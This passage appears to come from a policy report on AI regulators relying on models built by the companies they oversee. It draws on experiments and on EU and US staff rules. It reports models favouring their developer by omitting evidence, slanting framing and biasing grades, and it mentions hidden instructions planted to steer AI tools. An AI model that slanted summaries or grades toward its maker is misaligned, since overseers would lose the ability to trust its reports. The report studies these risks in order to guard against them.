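The giraffe experiment shows how that could work. The note about the bet was in plain view, and most models identified it as an attempt to manipulate them, yet many still changed their estimates. A company could openly write in its report that a delay would keep a medical tool from patients. An official reading this would recognise it as an argument and could discount it, but a model might let it influence an estimate of the risk described in a different chapter, and the official would see only the estimate. Betley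 and colleagues did not test such documents, so the size of any effect is unknown.

A company could also test several versions of its reports on the models that regulators are known to use, and revise them until the models rate them highly. If Żatuchin is right that different models favor similar prose, one version would work on all of them. This would leave nothing to detect and would probably break no rule.

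### Where a slant does most damage

Omission is the hardest kind of bias for an official to notice, because nothing in the summary is false. In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one at another company. The user asked only for the titles and short summaries of relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 mentioned this paper in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

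Summarizing a safety report involves the same kind of selection. Suppose an outside evaluator found the company's safeguards effective but had only four days to test them. A summary could include the finding but leave out how short the test was. The official would then give the evaluation more weight than it deserves, and could discover this only by reading the original.

Framing is easier to see but still hard to object to. When Claude Fable 5 did mention the paper about dull jobs, it also described it as more of an argument for leaving when Anthropic had made the offer than when Anthropic was the current employer. On a scale from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving), the descriptions averaged 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. The shift is small, and readers of either version would have learned roughly what the paper argues. In a regulator's options paper, a similar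 shift could make a formal information request sound like an escalation and another informal meeting sound like the natural next step.

Claude Fable 5 disclosed a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models that Betley and colleagues tested mentioned possible bias in fewer than 1 percent of their answers. Such a warning is useful, but an official who reads it still won't know which paper is missing.

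Ranking can turn a small bias into a large effect when staff read only the top of the list. Suppose 40 incident reports have urgency scores from 60 to 99, one at each point, and staff have time to read the top ten. A report that deserves 92 points would be eighth. If the tool takes off five points because the report concerns the tool's own developer, the report falls to 87, behind eleven others, and staff never read it. Five points out of 100 is close to the partiality that Finke and Casper measured for Anthropic, but they measured favourable language rather than urgency, so the comparison is only a guide to scale.

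Grading has the same problem when a result is close to a threshold. Suppose the AI Office tests a developer's model with 5,000 dangerous requests and expects it to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The model refuses 4,700, or 94 percent, and should fail. If the AI grader wrongly counts 50 harmful answers as refusals, the model passes. An official who regrades a random sample of 250 answers would find two or three mistakes on average and would probably conclude that the grader works well.

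Labels that say which model wrote an answer can bias a model's grading. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file of questions with four answers each. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. Both agents more often picked answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. Claude Code also preferred answers labelled as Claude's to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A vaguer request for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex.

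Two other results suggest that the labels are the main problem. Finke and Casper had models score answers without labels showing which company's model had written each one, and found no favouritism. A study by Germani and Spitale, described by the University of Zurich, found that naming the source of a text biases how models judge it. A regulator can therefore reduce this bias easily by removing company names before an AI tool grades anything, but that won't work for a safety report, which describes the company's own systems throughout.

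### From a slanted answer to a changed decision

A slanted answer changes a decision only if the official acts on it. Officials may do so because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and experiments show that AI can also change what people think.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now old, and few participants had a professional duty to get the answer right. But the experiment resembles one way regulators use AI, since an official who drafts a guideline with an assistant also chooses among sentences that a model suggests.

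Current AI systems are far more persuasive when they are set to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are a reason to worry about a developer secretly giving a model that goal, but they do not show that an ordinary summarising tool changes its users' minds.

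Unlike the participants in both experiments, officials have the original documents, colleagues who may disagree and, in a formal case, company lawyers who will attack any mistake that hurts their client. But while a company will contest a summary that makes its model look too dangerous, it has no reason to correct one that makes the model look too safe. Bias in a company's favour is therefore the most likely to remain uncorrected when the regulator makes its decision.

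Partiality as small as the measured 0.04 or 0.05 is more likely to affect borderline cases, such as whether to investigate an incident with no confirmed victims or accept a company's promise to fix a weakness later. It would probably not save a company whose model had clearly caused a disaster.

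## What does a regulator give up by relying on a regulated company's model?

A regulator that relies on a regulated company's AI model depends on a company it oversees, even if every answer the model gives is accurate. The company or its home government could cut off access. The company might also learn from officials' questions what they are investigating. And a regulator that cannot do its work without the model may hesitate to punish the company. Testing the model for bias would not remove any of these weaknesses, because they come from the commercial relationship.

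### Losing access

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers, a few hours after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order cited national security without giving details, and that it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

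The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before.

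Under an order like this, most officials at the AI Office would count as foreign nationals. If they had relied on Fable 5, they would have lost access overnight and been without it for almost three weeks, despite breaking no rule or contract. A US regulator would also have lost access at first, but might have been among the agencies that got Mythos back early.

The disruption was limited, however. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an office using Claude Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected, and the order was not aimed at European regulators. The timing of a suspension is more worrying than its length, because a government is most likely to suspend a model when someone has found a security problem in it, which is also when the AI Office would most need to investigate. If the Office's tool ran on the same model, staff would lose the tool when they needed it for that investigation.

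Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department shows another way to lose a supplier. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that on 27 February President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

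One of the agencies that stopped using Anthropic's products was itself a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, according to Reuters' *US Treasury, federal housing agency ending use of Anthropic products* (2026). It stopped because of the president's order, not because Anthropic had withdrawn anything. A US regulator can therefore lose an AI tool because its own government is in a dispute with the supplier, even if the regulator has no complaint about the tool.

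The harm from such a loss depends on what alternatives an agency has. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a Treasury spokesman said that about 100 engineers had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use, already ran on several models. NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both based on Claude, and it was unclear whether either had a substitute. These examples are mildly reassuring, but many of the uses were new. An AI regulator that had spent years building its procedures around one model would find it harder to switch.

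Some agencies could soon return to Anthropic's products. The GSA (2026), which handles federal purchasing, restored them after a judge in California paused the president's directive on 26 March. In August, the same judge ruled that Hegseth's designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic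 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning also applies when a model is still running but refuses a task. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that this fear was reasonable even if the company could not reach the model after delivering it. An AI regulator could run into similar refusals. To test whether a developer's model can resist attack, staff might ask an AI tool to write attack code. Anthropic restricts cybersecurity work on Fable 5, and it acknowledges that many users find its safeguards too broad. If the tool refused, staff could not use it for that test.

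Neither the president's order nor Hegseth's designation applied to European regulators. The dispute matters to them mainly because it shows that Washington will use its power over an AI company even when this disrupts uninvolved customers. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Dagens PS, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The administration could retaliate by cutting off the Commission's access to American models. Neither of the 2026 cases involved such a threat, so this is a risk to plan for but not a likely response to the first fine.

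### What a supplier can learn from queries

An official who suspects that a company has hidden a security incident must describe the suspicion and supply the evidence to get useful help from an AI tool. If that company runs the tool and can read the query, it learns about the investigation before the regulator contacts it. It could then prepare its defence or quietly fix the problem so that later tests would not detect it.

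The supplier might learn about an investigation even without reading the text, because a company that bills for usage knows how much a customer sends and when. If the AI Office had its own account and suddenly processed thousands of pages in the week after an incident, the company could guess why. The signal is weak when the whole Commission shares one service, because three investigators' usage would be hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

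Queries can also expose one company's information to a competitor. An official who uses an OpenAI model to summarise Anthropic's Model Report sends details of Anthropic's safety measures and their limits to a rival's system. Company separation would make this more common, because officials who cannot use a company's own model on its documents are more likely to use a competitor's.

Technical arrangements and contracts can prevent much of this. According to a Commission record published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the pilot version of GPT@EC reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and was designed to keep all information under the Commission's control. Together with the contractual ban on storing or viewing prompts, this design should stop OpenAI from seeing what officials ask.

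However, the regulator would need to secure the same terms for every new model, and suppliers may not always offer them. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A regulator that refuses to have its data stored might have to do without the strongest model. An official investigating a break-in may also paste in attack logs, which could look like the misuse that the supplier monitors for. Some of the regulator's most sensitive files would then be among those the supplier is most likely to notice.

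Keeping queries private also prevents the supplier from noticing when its model behaves strangely, so the regulator has to watch for this itself.

### Penalising a supplier

If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw the model behind the AI Office's tool, the order could shut down the tool. At the net speed-up of 1.5 from the earlier example, the safety team would then lose a third of its output, probably in the middle of its largest case so far. Even an honest manager could see this as a reason to accept a promise from the company instead of ordering the withdrawal.

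A regulator that fined its AI supplier would not lose access to the model, but the supplier could still raise its price when the contract ended. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, offered their services to US agencies for a dollar a year per agency, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that they hoped for wide uptake. An agency that builds its procedures around a tool at that price may have little room to bargain later. Vaintrob expects governments' bargaining power to shrink as fewer companies build frontier models, and warns that suppliers could use their position to evade oversight.

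The Commission already treats much smaller benefits as a risk. It forbids companies to pay for its staff's business trips, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. The dollar offers went to American agencies, not the Commission, but a nearly free AI service for a whole regulator would be worth far more than a few business trips.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic even though it depended on the company's model, Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran after blacklisting the company. But unlike an office of 145 people, the Pentagon was able to give itself six months to stop using Claude, and it can offer a rival supplier a very large contract.

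Companies can depend on governments too. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. Bove points out that the company relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. The AI Office is too small a customer to have this kind of influence, but it can restrict sales across the EU, a market worth much more to a developer than the Office's software budget.

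A regulator therefore seems unlikely to openly refuse to punish a supplier. It would more probably show reluctance in choices that officials can easily defend, such as holding another informal dialogue before opening a formal case. Since the Commission already prefers to start with dialogues, an outsider could hardly tell whether dependence on the company had influenced the decision.

### How the EU treats human advisers

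The EU has rules against hiring advisers with a stake in the outcome, and campaigners have tried to apply them to AI policy. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the Ombudsman about consultancies that had helped the AI Office with the Code of Practice. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* describes their case. The French consultancy Wavestone had agreed in 2023 to help Microsoft bring its AI assistant, Copilot, to French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award the following year. Intellera, an Italian consultancy, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's own tender had excluded companies with conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract.

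Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the complainants also said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In the spring of 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None concerned the consultancies, though one concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and a code of practice. The complaint therefore shows what campaigners think the rules require, but it cannot serve as a precedent.

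In 2020, the European Ombudsman examined the Commission's decision to pay BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, for a study on how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. She found that the Commission could have done more to check for a conflict of interest, but mainly blamed the EU's procurement rules, which were later changed. After another inquiry, into a consultancy's study of merger decisions, the Ombudsman welcomed an update to the Commission's internal guidance on such conflicts. In September 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into the appointment of the Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists his chairmanship of a supervisory board among the campaigners' concerns.

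An AI developer has a stronger financial conflict of interest than Wavestone, because the Code concerns the developer's own models, while Wavestone helps customers use another company's AI products. But the test in the tender was whether an interest could harm the work under the contract. An interest in the outcome could clearly harm a consultant's advice. A software supplier is paid to keep a general service running, and it may do that well whatever its view of the Code.

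The difference is small when officials use the service for work that consultants once did. If a model groups the consultation replies and drafts the options paper, its developer has as much reason to influence the result as a consultancy would. The conflict rules would make more sense if they covered what officials use the model for. There is no need to stop officials from translating a meeting invitation with an OpenAI model, but the Commission should have to explain why it used one to help draft rules for OpenAI.

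Checks on the contract alone could also miss the company that built the model. GPT@EC's pilot used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so a check of only Microsoft's interests would have missed OpenAI's. The Commission can usually find another consultant if one has a conflict of interest, but every company that builds frontier models has an interest in how the Commission regulates these models.

### Boeing and the aviation regulator

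For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on the companies it regulates. The law lets it delegate certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, who check their employer's designs on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. It also described FAA managers overruling their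 own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who does delegated work and provide them with advisers from its own staff. The law also penalises managers who interfere with these employees, and it limits delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed them.

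Congress kept delegation, though, partly because ending it would have been so expensive. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. After the crashes, the FAA issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX itself, but since 2025 it has again let Boeing issue some of them, in alternating weeks, so that FAA inspectors have more time to watch production.

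The comparison with AI tools fails in several ways. Boeing's employees had legal authority to approve parts of the company's aircraft, whereas a model that summarises a safety report does not approve anything. The employees also knew which product they were judging and which manager could end their careers, while a software supplier may never know that its model has read a particular file. Much of the MCAS failure came from Boeing not telling the FAA enough, which could also have happened without delegation.

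An AI regulator could be worse off than the FAA in one respect. If its staff use a model informally all day, it may not know which judgments came from the model. The FAA had a record of the tasks it had delegated, so Congress could say which ones the agency had to take back.

### Ordinary software and rival suppliers

Regulators have long bought software from companies they regulate. The European Commission fined Microsoft more than €2 billion between 2004 and 2013 while its own offices ran on Microsoft's products, which is probably the best evidence that a regulator can depend on a supplier and still punish it. But if Microsoft had stopped selling to the Commission, officials could have kept using the copies of Windows and Word already on their computers, whereas a regulator can lose access within hours to a model that runs on the supplier's servers. Unlike Word, an AI tool might also suggest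 what a decision against its supplier should say, and that suggestion could be biased.

Contracts protect a regulator's data better than its access to a model. A supplier that promises not to read prompts and then reads them risks a lawsuit and the loss of a public-sector customer. But no contract with the Commission would have allowed Anthropic to ignore the US order in June, and compensation for the interruption would not have completed any cases.

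Competition between suppliers helps a regulator keep access to a model and makes it easier to penalise any one supplier. If the AI Office can move its work to another model within a week, a developer gains little by threatening to withdraw its own. But the replacement has to be good enough, and the Office would need to test it for its own slants. Changing from one American company to another would also not protect the Office from an American order that covered both. GPT@EC includes models from Mistral, a French company, which gives the Commission some protection against such an order. A model that the Office ran on its own computers would do the same.

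Using several suppliers also gives more companies a chance to see the regulator's queries, unless each contract is equally strict. Even so, the State Department was better placed than NASA in February because its chatbot already used several models. A regulator that waited for a dispute to look for another supplier would have to choose, test and buy the replacement while its cases were on hold.

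## What rules limit AI use by regulators' staff today?

No public rule appears to stop an AI regulator's staff from using a regulated company's model on the grounds that the company could gain influence over its own regulation. Existing rules mostly protect confidential information and keep officials responsible for their decisions. The AI Office's strictest rules cover public chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do not automatically cover GPT@EC, which, like ChatGPT, can run on OpenAI's models.

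### The Commission's five rules

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so its staff follow the Commission's rules on AI. A Commission steering board adopted the first set on 27 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*. The Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* cover only third-party tools that are publicly available online. Their five rules bind contractors and seconded national experts as well as officials.

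Rule 1 forbids staff to give an online model personal data or any information that is not public. The Commission is concerned that the model's provider receives whatever staff type and could reuse it in answers to other people. The rule stops the AI Office from entering most of the material that AI could help with, including incident reports, whistleblowers' tips and the unpublished parts of safety reports. It may also bar questions that would reveal a suspicion about a company. The rule therefore helps keep an investigation secret from that company, although the Commission's stated aim was to prevent leaks to the public.

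Under rule 2, staff should critically assess every answer for bias and factual errors. The Commission warned in 2023 that bias can come from poor training data, but also from "biases deliberately built in the algorithm". It offers the same remedy whether a developer slanted the model on purpose or made an honest mistake, which is for the official to read the answer carefully. Careful reading might catch an implausible number but would often miss an omission.

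Under Rule 3, staff should check that a model's output does not infringe copyright. This is difficult because, as the Commission noted, the models of the time could not properly credit their sources. The rule has little to do with whether a regulator's judgment is sound.

Rule 4 matters more for enforcement. Staff must never directly copy a model's output into public documents, notably legally binding ones, so a decision to fine a developer could not include a paragraph pasted from ChatGPT. But officials can still paraphrase the output, and the rule does not cover internal papers. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for published criticism of a company's safety tests, and the chatbot leaves out the strongest criticism. The official then writes a memo, in their own words, advising against an investigation. The memo complies with Rule 4, and if the Office accepts the advice, it may never publish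 a document about the case.

Under Rule 5, staff must never rely on online models for critical and time-sensitive processes, which would probably include sorting reports of serious incidents. The Commission's reason is that online services can be slow or unavailable. Fable 5, for example, was unavailable for almost three weeks in June 2026. This concern would not apply to a tool that was always available but ranked the reports badly.

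None of the five rules requires staff to disclose that they used AI.

### The 2025 revision and GPT@EC

The Commission revised the guidelines in July 2025. Le Borgne requested the revision and related documents that November, in *Guidelines for staff on the use of online available generative Artificial Intelligences*, and the Commission released ten guides in December. The clearest change is that the staff guide now belongs to a much larger set, which includes guides for managers, on procurement, on open-source software and on handling sensitive but unclassified information in AI systems. This last guide suggests that the Commission expects some sensitive information to enter AI systems, since a complete ban would hardly need its own guide. The five rules above date from 2023, and the revision may have changed their wording.

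The Commission's 2023 guidelines left its internal tools to be assessed case by case under its ordinary rules for IT systems. Whether an official may use an OpenAI model to summarise an unpublished safety report from the company can therefore depend on how the official accesses the model. Pasting the report into ChatGPT would break rule 1. Giving it to an OpenAI model through GPT@EC might be allowed, because the Commission controls the service and its contracts protect the data. Either summary could be equally slanted, because a secure connection does not change how OpenAI trained the model.

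The AI Office may have stricter internal conditions that it has not published. Haeck (2025) asked the Commission in September 2025 for its staff guidelines on GPT@EC, data on how much staff use it, and correspondence with its suppliers. Those documents would help show what officials may do with the tool and whether they follow the rules.

In July 2024, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no standard process for verifying the output of AI tools, and that the owner of each system had to design their own. The Commission also had no standard process for monitoring how staff used the tools, although it was preparing best-practice guidelines for system owners.

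GPT@EC does keep records. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) describes logs for security and billing, and a component that monitors prompts and answers for abuse. The Commission encrypts users' interactions and keeps them for 90 days. A supervisor could use them to investigate a misleading summary from last week, but they are less useful for enforcement. The illustrative 14.5-week case would last about 101 days, so the first prompts would be gone before it ended, and any court challenge would come later still. Unless officials copied their prompts into the case file, nobody could reconstruct what they had asked.

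### How the Ombudsman limits its own staff

The European Ombudsman is testing GPT@EC in its own office. The European Commission, the institution the Ombudsman investigates most closely, runs the tool, so the Ombudsman is in a similar position to the AI Office with OpenAI.

The European Ombudsman's staff may not use AI to take decisions, make recommendations, determine outcomes, judge whether a complaint is admissible or decide which complaints come first. They may use it to edit drafts, research the law and summarise large documents, but they must check the results. The EDPS uses the same tool but rules out only fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. An EDPS official could therefore ask the model which complaints look most urgent before making a decision, which the Ombudsman's rules do not allow.

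The European Ombudsman keeps this work with people, even though its caseload makes sorting complaints an obvious task to automate. It handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025 with 75 permanent posts, or about 47 per post, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Complaints had risen by 54 percent in a year, and The Brussels Times reported that the office attributed some of the increase to AI chatbots directing more people to it.

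AI can still influence decisions under the rule, because staff may rely on GPT@EC's summary of the evidence when they decide whether to pursue a complaint.

The Ombudsman also has an agreement with the Commission that bars Commission staff from reading the Ombudsman's drafts and case files without permission. The Ombudsman calls this protection essential to its independence. A small number of authorised staff in the Commission's IT department can access users' personal data because the Commission needs this access to run the service. The agreement addresses the risk that the Commission learns about an inquiry from the Ombudsman's queries, but it would not help detect a model that described the Commission too favourably. The Ombudsman's only safeguard against that is its general requirement that staff check the output.

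### What the Ombudsman asked of the Commission

Before it tested GPT@EC, the Ombudsman examined three AI tools that the Commission was planning. One would summarise public feedback on proposed laws, another would search company documents in competition cases, and the third would draft replies to complaints that national authorities had broken EU law.

The competition tool is the closest to the AI Office's work. Staff would label a sample of documents, and the tool would learn from the sample to categorise the rest and rank them by relevance. The Commission said that companies under investigation already used such tools, and promised data security, respect for the companies' procedural rights and continuous human oversight. It did not address what would happen if it investigated the tool's supplier, which is quite possible because large technology companies sell this kind of software and are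 often targets of competition cases.

The Ombudsman asked how the Commission would prevent automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny) among staff using the complaints tool. The Commission replied that the tool would give separate suggestions for each issue, and that staff would choose among them and assemble the reply, which their superiors would approve as usual. This forces staff to make some choices, but they might still overlook an option that the tool did not offer.

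Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry in December 2024. In her *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*, she wrote that officials must not rubber-stamp a machine's proposals and that managers should encourage staff to depart from them. She also doubted that human oversight could ever be complete, because officials who repeated all of the machine's reasoning would lose the time it saved.

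In her most far-reaching argument, O'Reilly asked the Commission to consider whether the EU's legal limits on delegation should also apply to powerful AI. EU case law allows institutions to delegate clearly defined powers that they can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy. If the same limits applied to AI, the AI Office could probably let a model count how many dangerous requests a developer's system refused, since staff can check the count, but could not let it decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The judgment that O'Reilly cited concerned powers given to an EU agency, not software, and her note is not binding. Still, her argument offers a legal reason to reserve some tasks for staff without having to show that a model is biased.

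The AI Act adds little protection here. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as migration, employment and law enforcement. O'Reilly pointed out that tools for narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt. A tool that summarised developers' safety reports for the AI Office would probably not count as high-risk.

### American and British rules

The United States has no dedicated federal AI regulator, but agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies under general laws. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train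 the people who operate them. An AI summary that an official reads along with other evidence might not count as high-impact, even if it determined which evidence the official looked at first.

A second memorandum from the same month, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies must seek contract terms that make it easier to change suppliers, and must not let suppliers train commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. These rules address two of the weaknesses of relying on a regulated company, but they apply to every AI supplier, whether or not the agency regulates it.

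The budget office came closest to addressing slanted answers in December 2025 with M-26-04, which carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI". Under the memo, language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. A model that played down its developer's accidents might fail the truthfulness requirement, but an agency would have to notice. The order also responded to political bias rather than commercial self-interest.

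State rules can rely mainly on lists of approved tools. The State of Oregon (2025) requires extra approval for tools outside its list and bars sensitive data from generative AI. Staff can use an approved tool, such as Microsoft's Copilot, without separate approval of their purpose, so the approval would not distinguish between using Copilot to tidy up a letter and using it in an inquiry into Microsoft.

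The British government's main guidance is the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. Its ten principles include lawful use, security and meaningful human control at the right stages. The government also requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Outsiders could learn from those records which model a department uses, but not how the model influenced a particular case.

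### The missing rule on independence

Most of these rules would do little about a summary that favoured the company that built the model:

| Purpose | Existing rules | Effect on a slanted summary |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Commission rule 1; the Ombudsman's agreement on case files; US limits on training with government data | None, unless the rule keeps the document away from the model |
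| Accuracy | Commission rule 2; US testing of high-impact AI | May catch false statements, but omissions are harder to find |
| Copyright | Commission rule 3 | None |
| Accountability | Commission rule 4; the Ombudsman's reserved tasks; human control in the UK | A named person decides, but may rely on the summary |
| Continuity of service | Commission rule 5 | None, except where staff avoid AI altogether |
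| Independence from suppliers | US terms on changing supplier and on neutral models | Makes it easier to replace the model, and covers mainly political slants |

The European Data Protection Supervisor revised its guidance on generative AI for EU institutions in October 2025, adding a checklist for complying with data protection law. In June 2026, the EU's intellectual property office replaced its 2023 staff rules on generative AI. Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* lists safety, transparency, human oversight and data protection among the new rules' aims.

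Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research* reports that the Commission's updated guidelines warn research funders about hidden instructions in the documents they process, which outsiders could use to steer AI tools. Under the guidelines, funders should prohibit such manipulation where relevant and build safeguards into their IT systems. The guidelines are not binding and cover research funding rather than AI regulation, but the AI Office could apply the same advice to developers' safety reports with few changes.

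The rule may be missing for ordinary reasons. Data protection, security and copyright law already applied to every public body when chatbots appeared, so officials adapted those rules to chatbots. Few public bodies regulate the companies that build their AI tools, so there is little reason for general staff guidelines to cover that case. An AI regulator could also have an unpublished policy, and a rule about suppliers would fit naturally in the Commission's procurement guide. The absence of a public rule therefore does not show that officials considered the risk and dismissed it.

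### Whether staff follow the rules

In November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Ombudsman about the European Commission's reply to a request for documents. A link in the reply contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses to show websites where visitors came from. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* quotes Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Council, who wants public bodies to disclose any use of generative AI in public documents and name the tool, even when staff have checked the output.

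The tag is strong evidence that someone copied the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the reply. An official may have used ChatGPT as a search engine, which rule 1 allows if the question contains only public information. Pasting the link into the reply could still break rule 4 if a reply to one person counts as a public document. The Commission answered that it had clear guidelines, constant human oversight and its own GPT tool, GPT@EC, but this did not explain why the link came from ChatGPT. It also dated its latest guidelines to May 2025, although the version it later released was known as the July revision.

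The outcome of the complaint is unclear, and the complaint was not among the three AI inquiries that Anjinho listed in spring 2026. One of those inquiries concerned compliance by outside experts rather than Commission staff.

A Polish company alleged that experts assessing its application for EU funding used third-party AI in a way that made the evaluation unfair. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* reported that Anjinho asked the Commission and its funding agency which rules applied and whether evaluators had to disclose AI use. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), published on 30 October, she called for stronger accountability and transparency. Without a record, neither a suspicious applicant nor an honest evaluator has much chance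 of proving whether a chatbot judged the proposal. The AI Office could face the same problem when it appoints outside experts to test a model.

People notice AI use when it leaves a trace or produces a suspicious result, so these cases are weak evidence of how common it is. A survey published by Microsoft in October 2025 found that 71 percent of UK employees had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. Microsoft has an interest in this finding because it sells approved tools to employers. The survey also covered employees in general, and regulators' staff may be more careful because they handle confidential files.

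Even a small amount of unapproved use could undermine a ban. Suppose 20 officials at the AI Office use GPT@EC and the Office then forbids all AI. Fifteen obey and lose the time they were saving, while five switch to chatbots on their own phones. The Office no longer has logs of any official's AI use. The five may also be sending case information to companies the Office regulates, without the contract terms that protected GPT@EC's data. If one of them drops a case because of a misleading summary, a supervisor reviewing the file would have no reason to suspect a model was involved.

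## Does human review keep a regulator independent?

Rules on staff use of AI usually rely on an official to check the output. This protects a regulator's independence only if officials notice when the model has steered them, and a quick check often misses even obvious mistakes.

### What a reviewer has to catch

An official who knows the subject may spot a false statement in a summary, such as a wrong refusal rate, because it looks odd. Omissions, such as leaving out the evaluator's four-day limit in the earlier example, are harder to spot from the summary alone, because every sentence can still be true. Flattering framing, such as opening with the company's safeguards and mentioning a failed test only near the end, is harder to spot for the same reason.

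Lawyers describe the same difficulty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders told researchers that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One discovered by reading the cases that AI research tools had cited real cases for principles those cases did not support.

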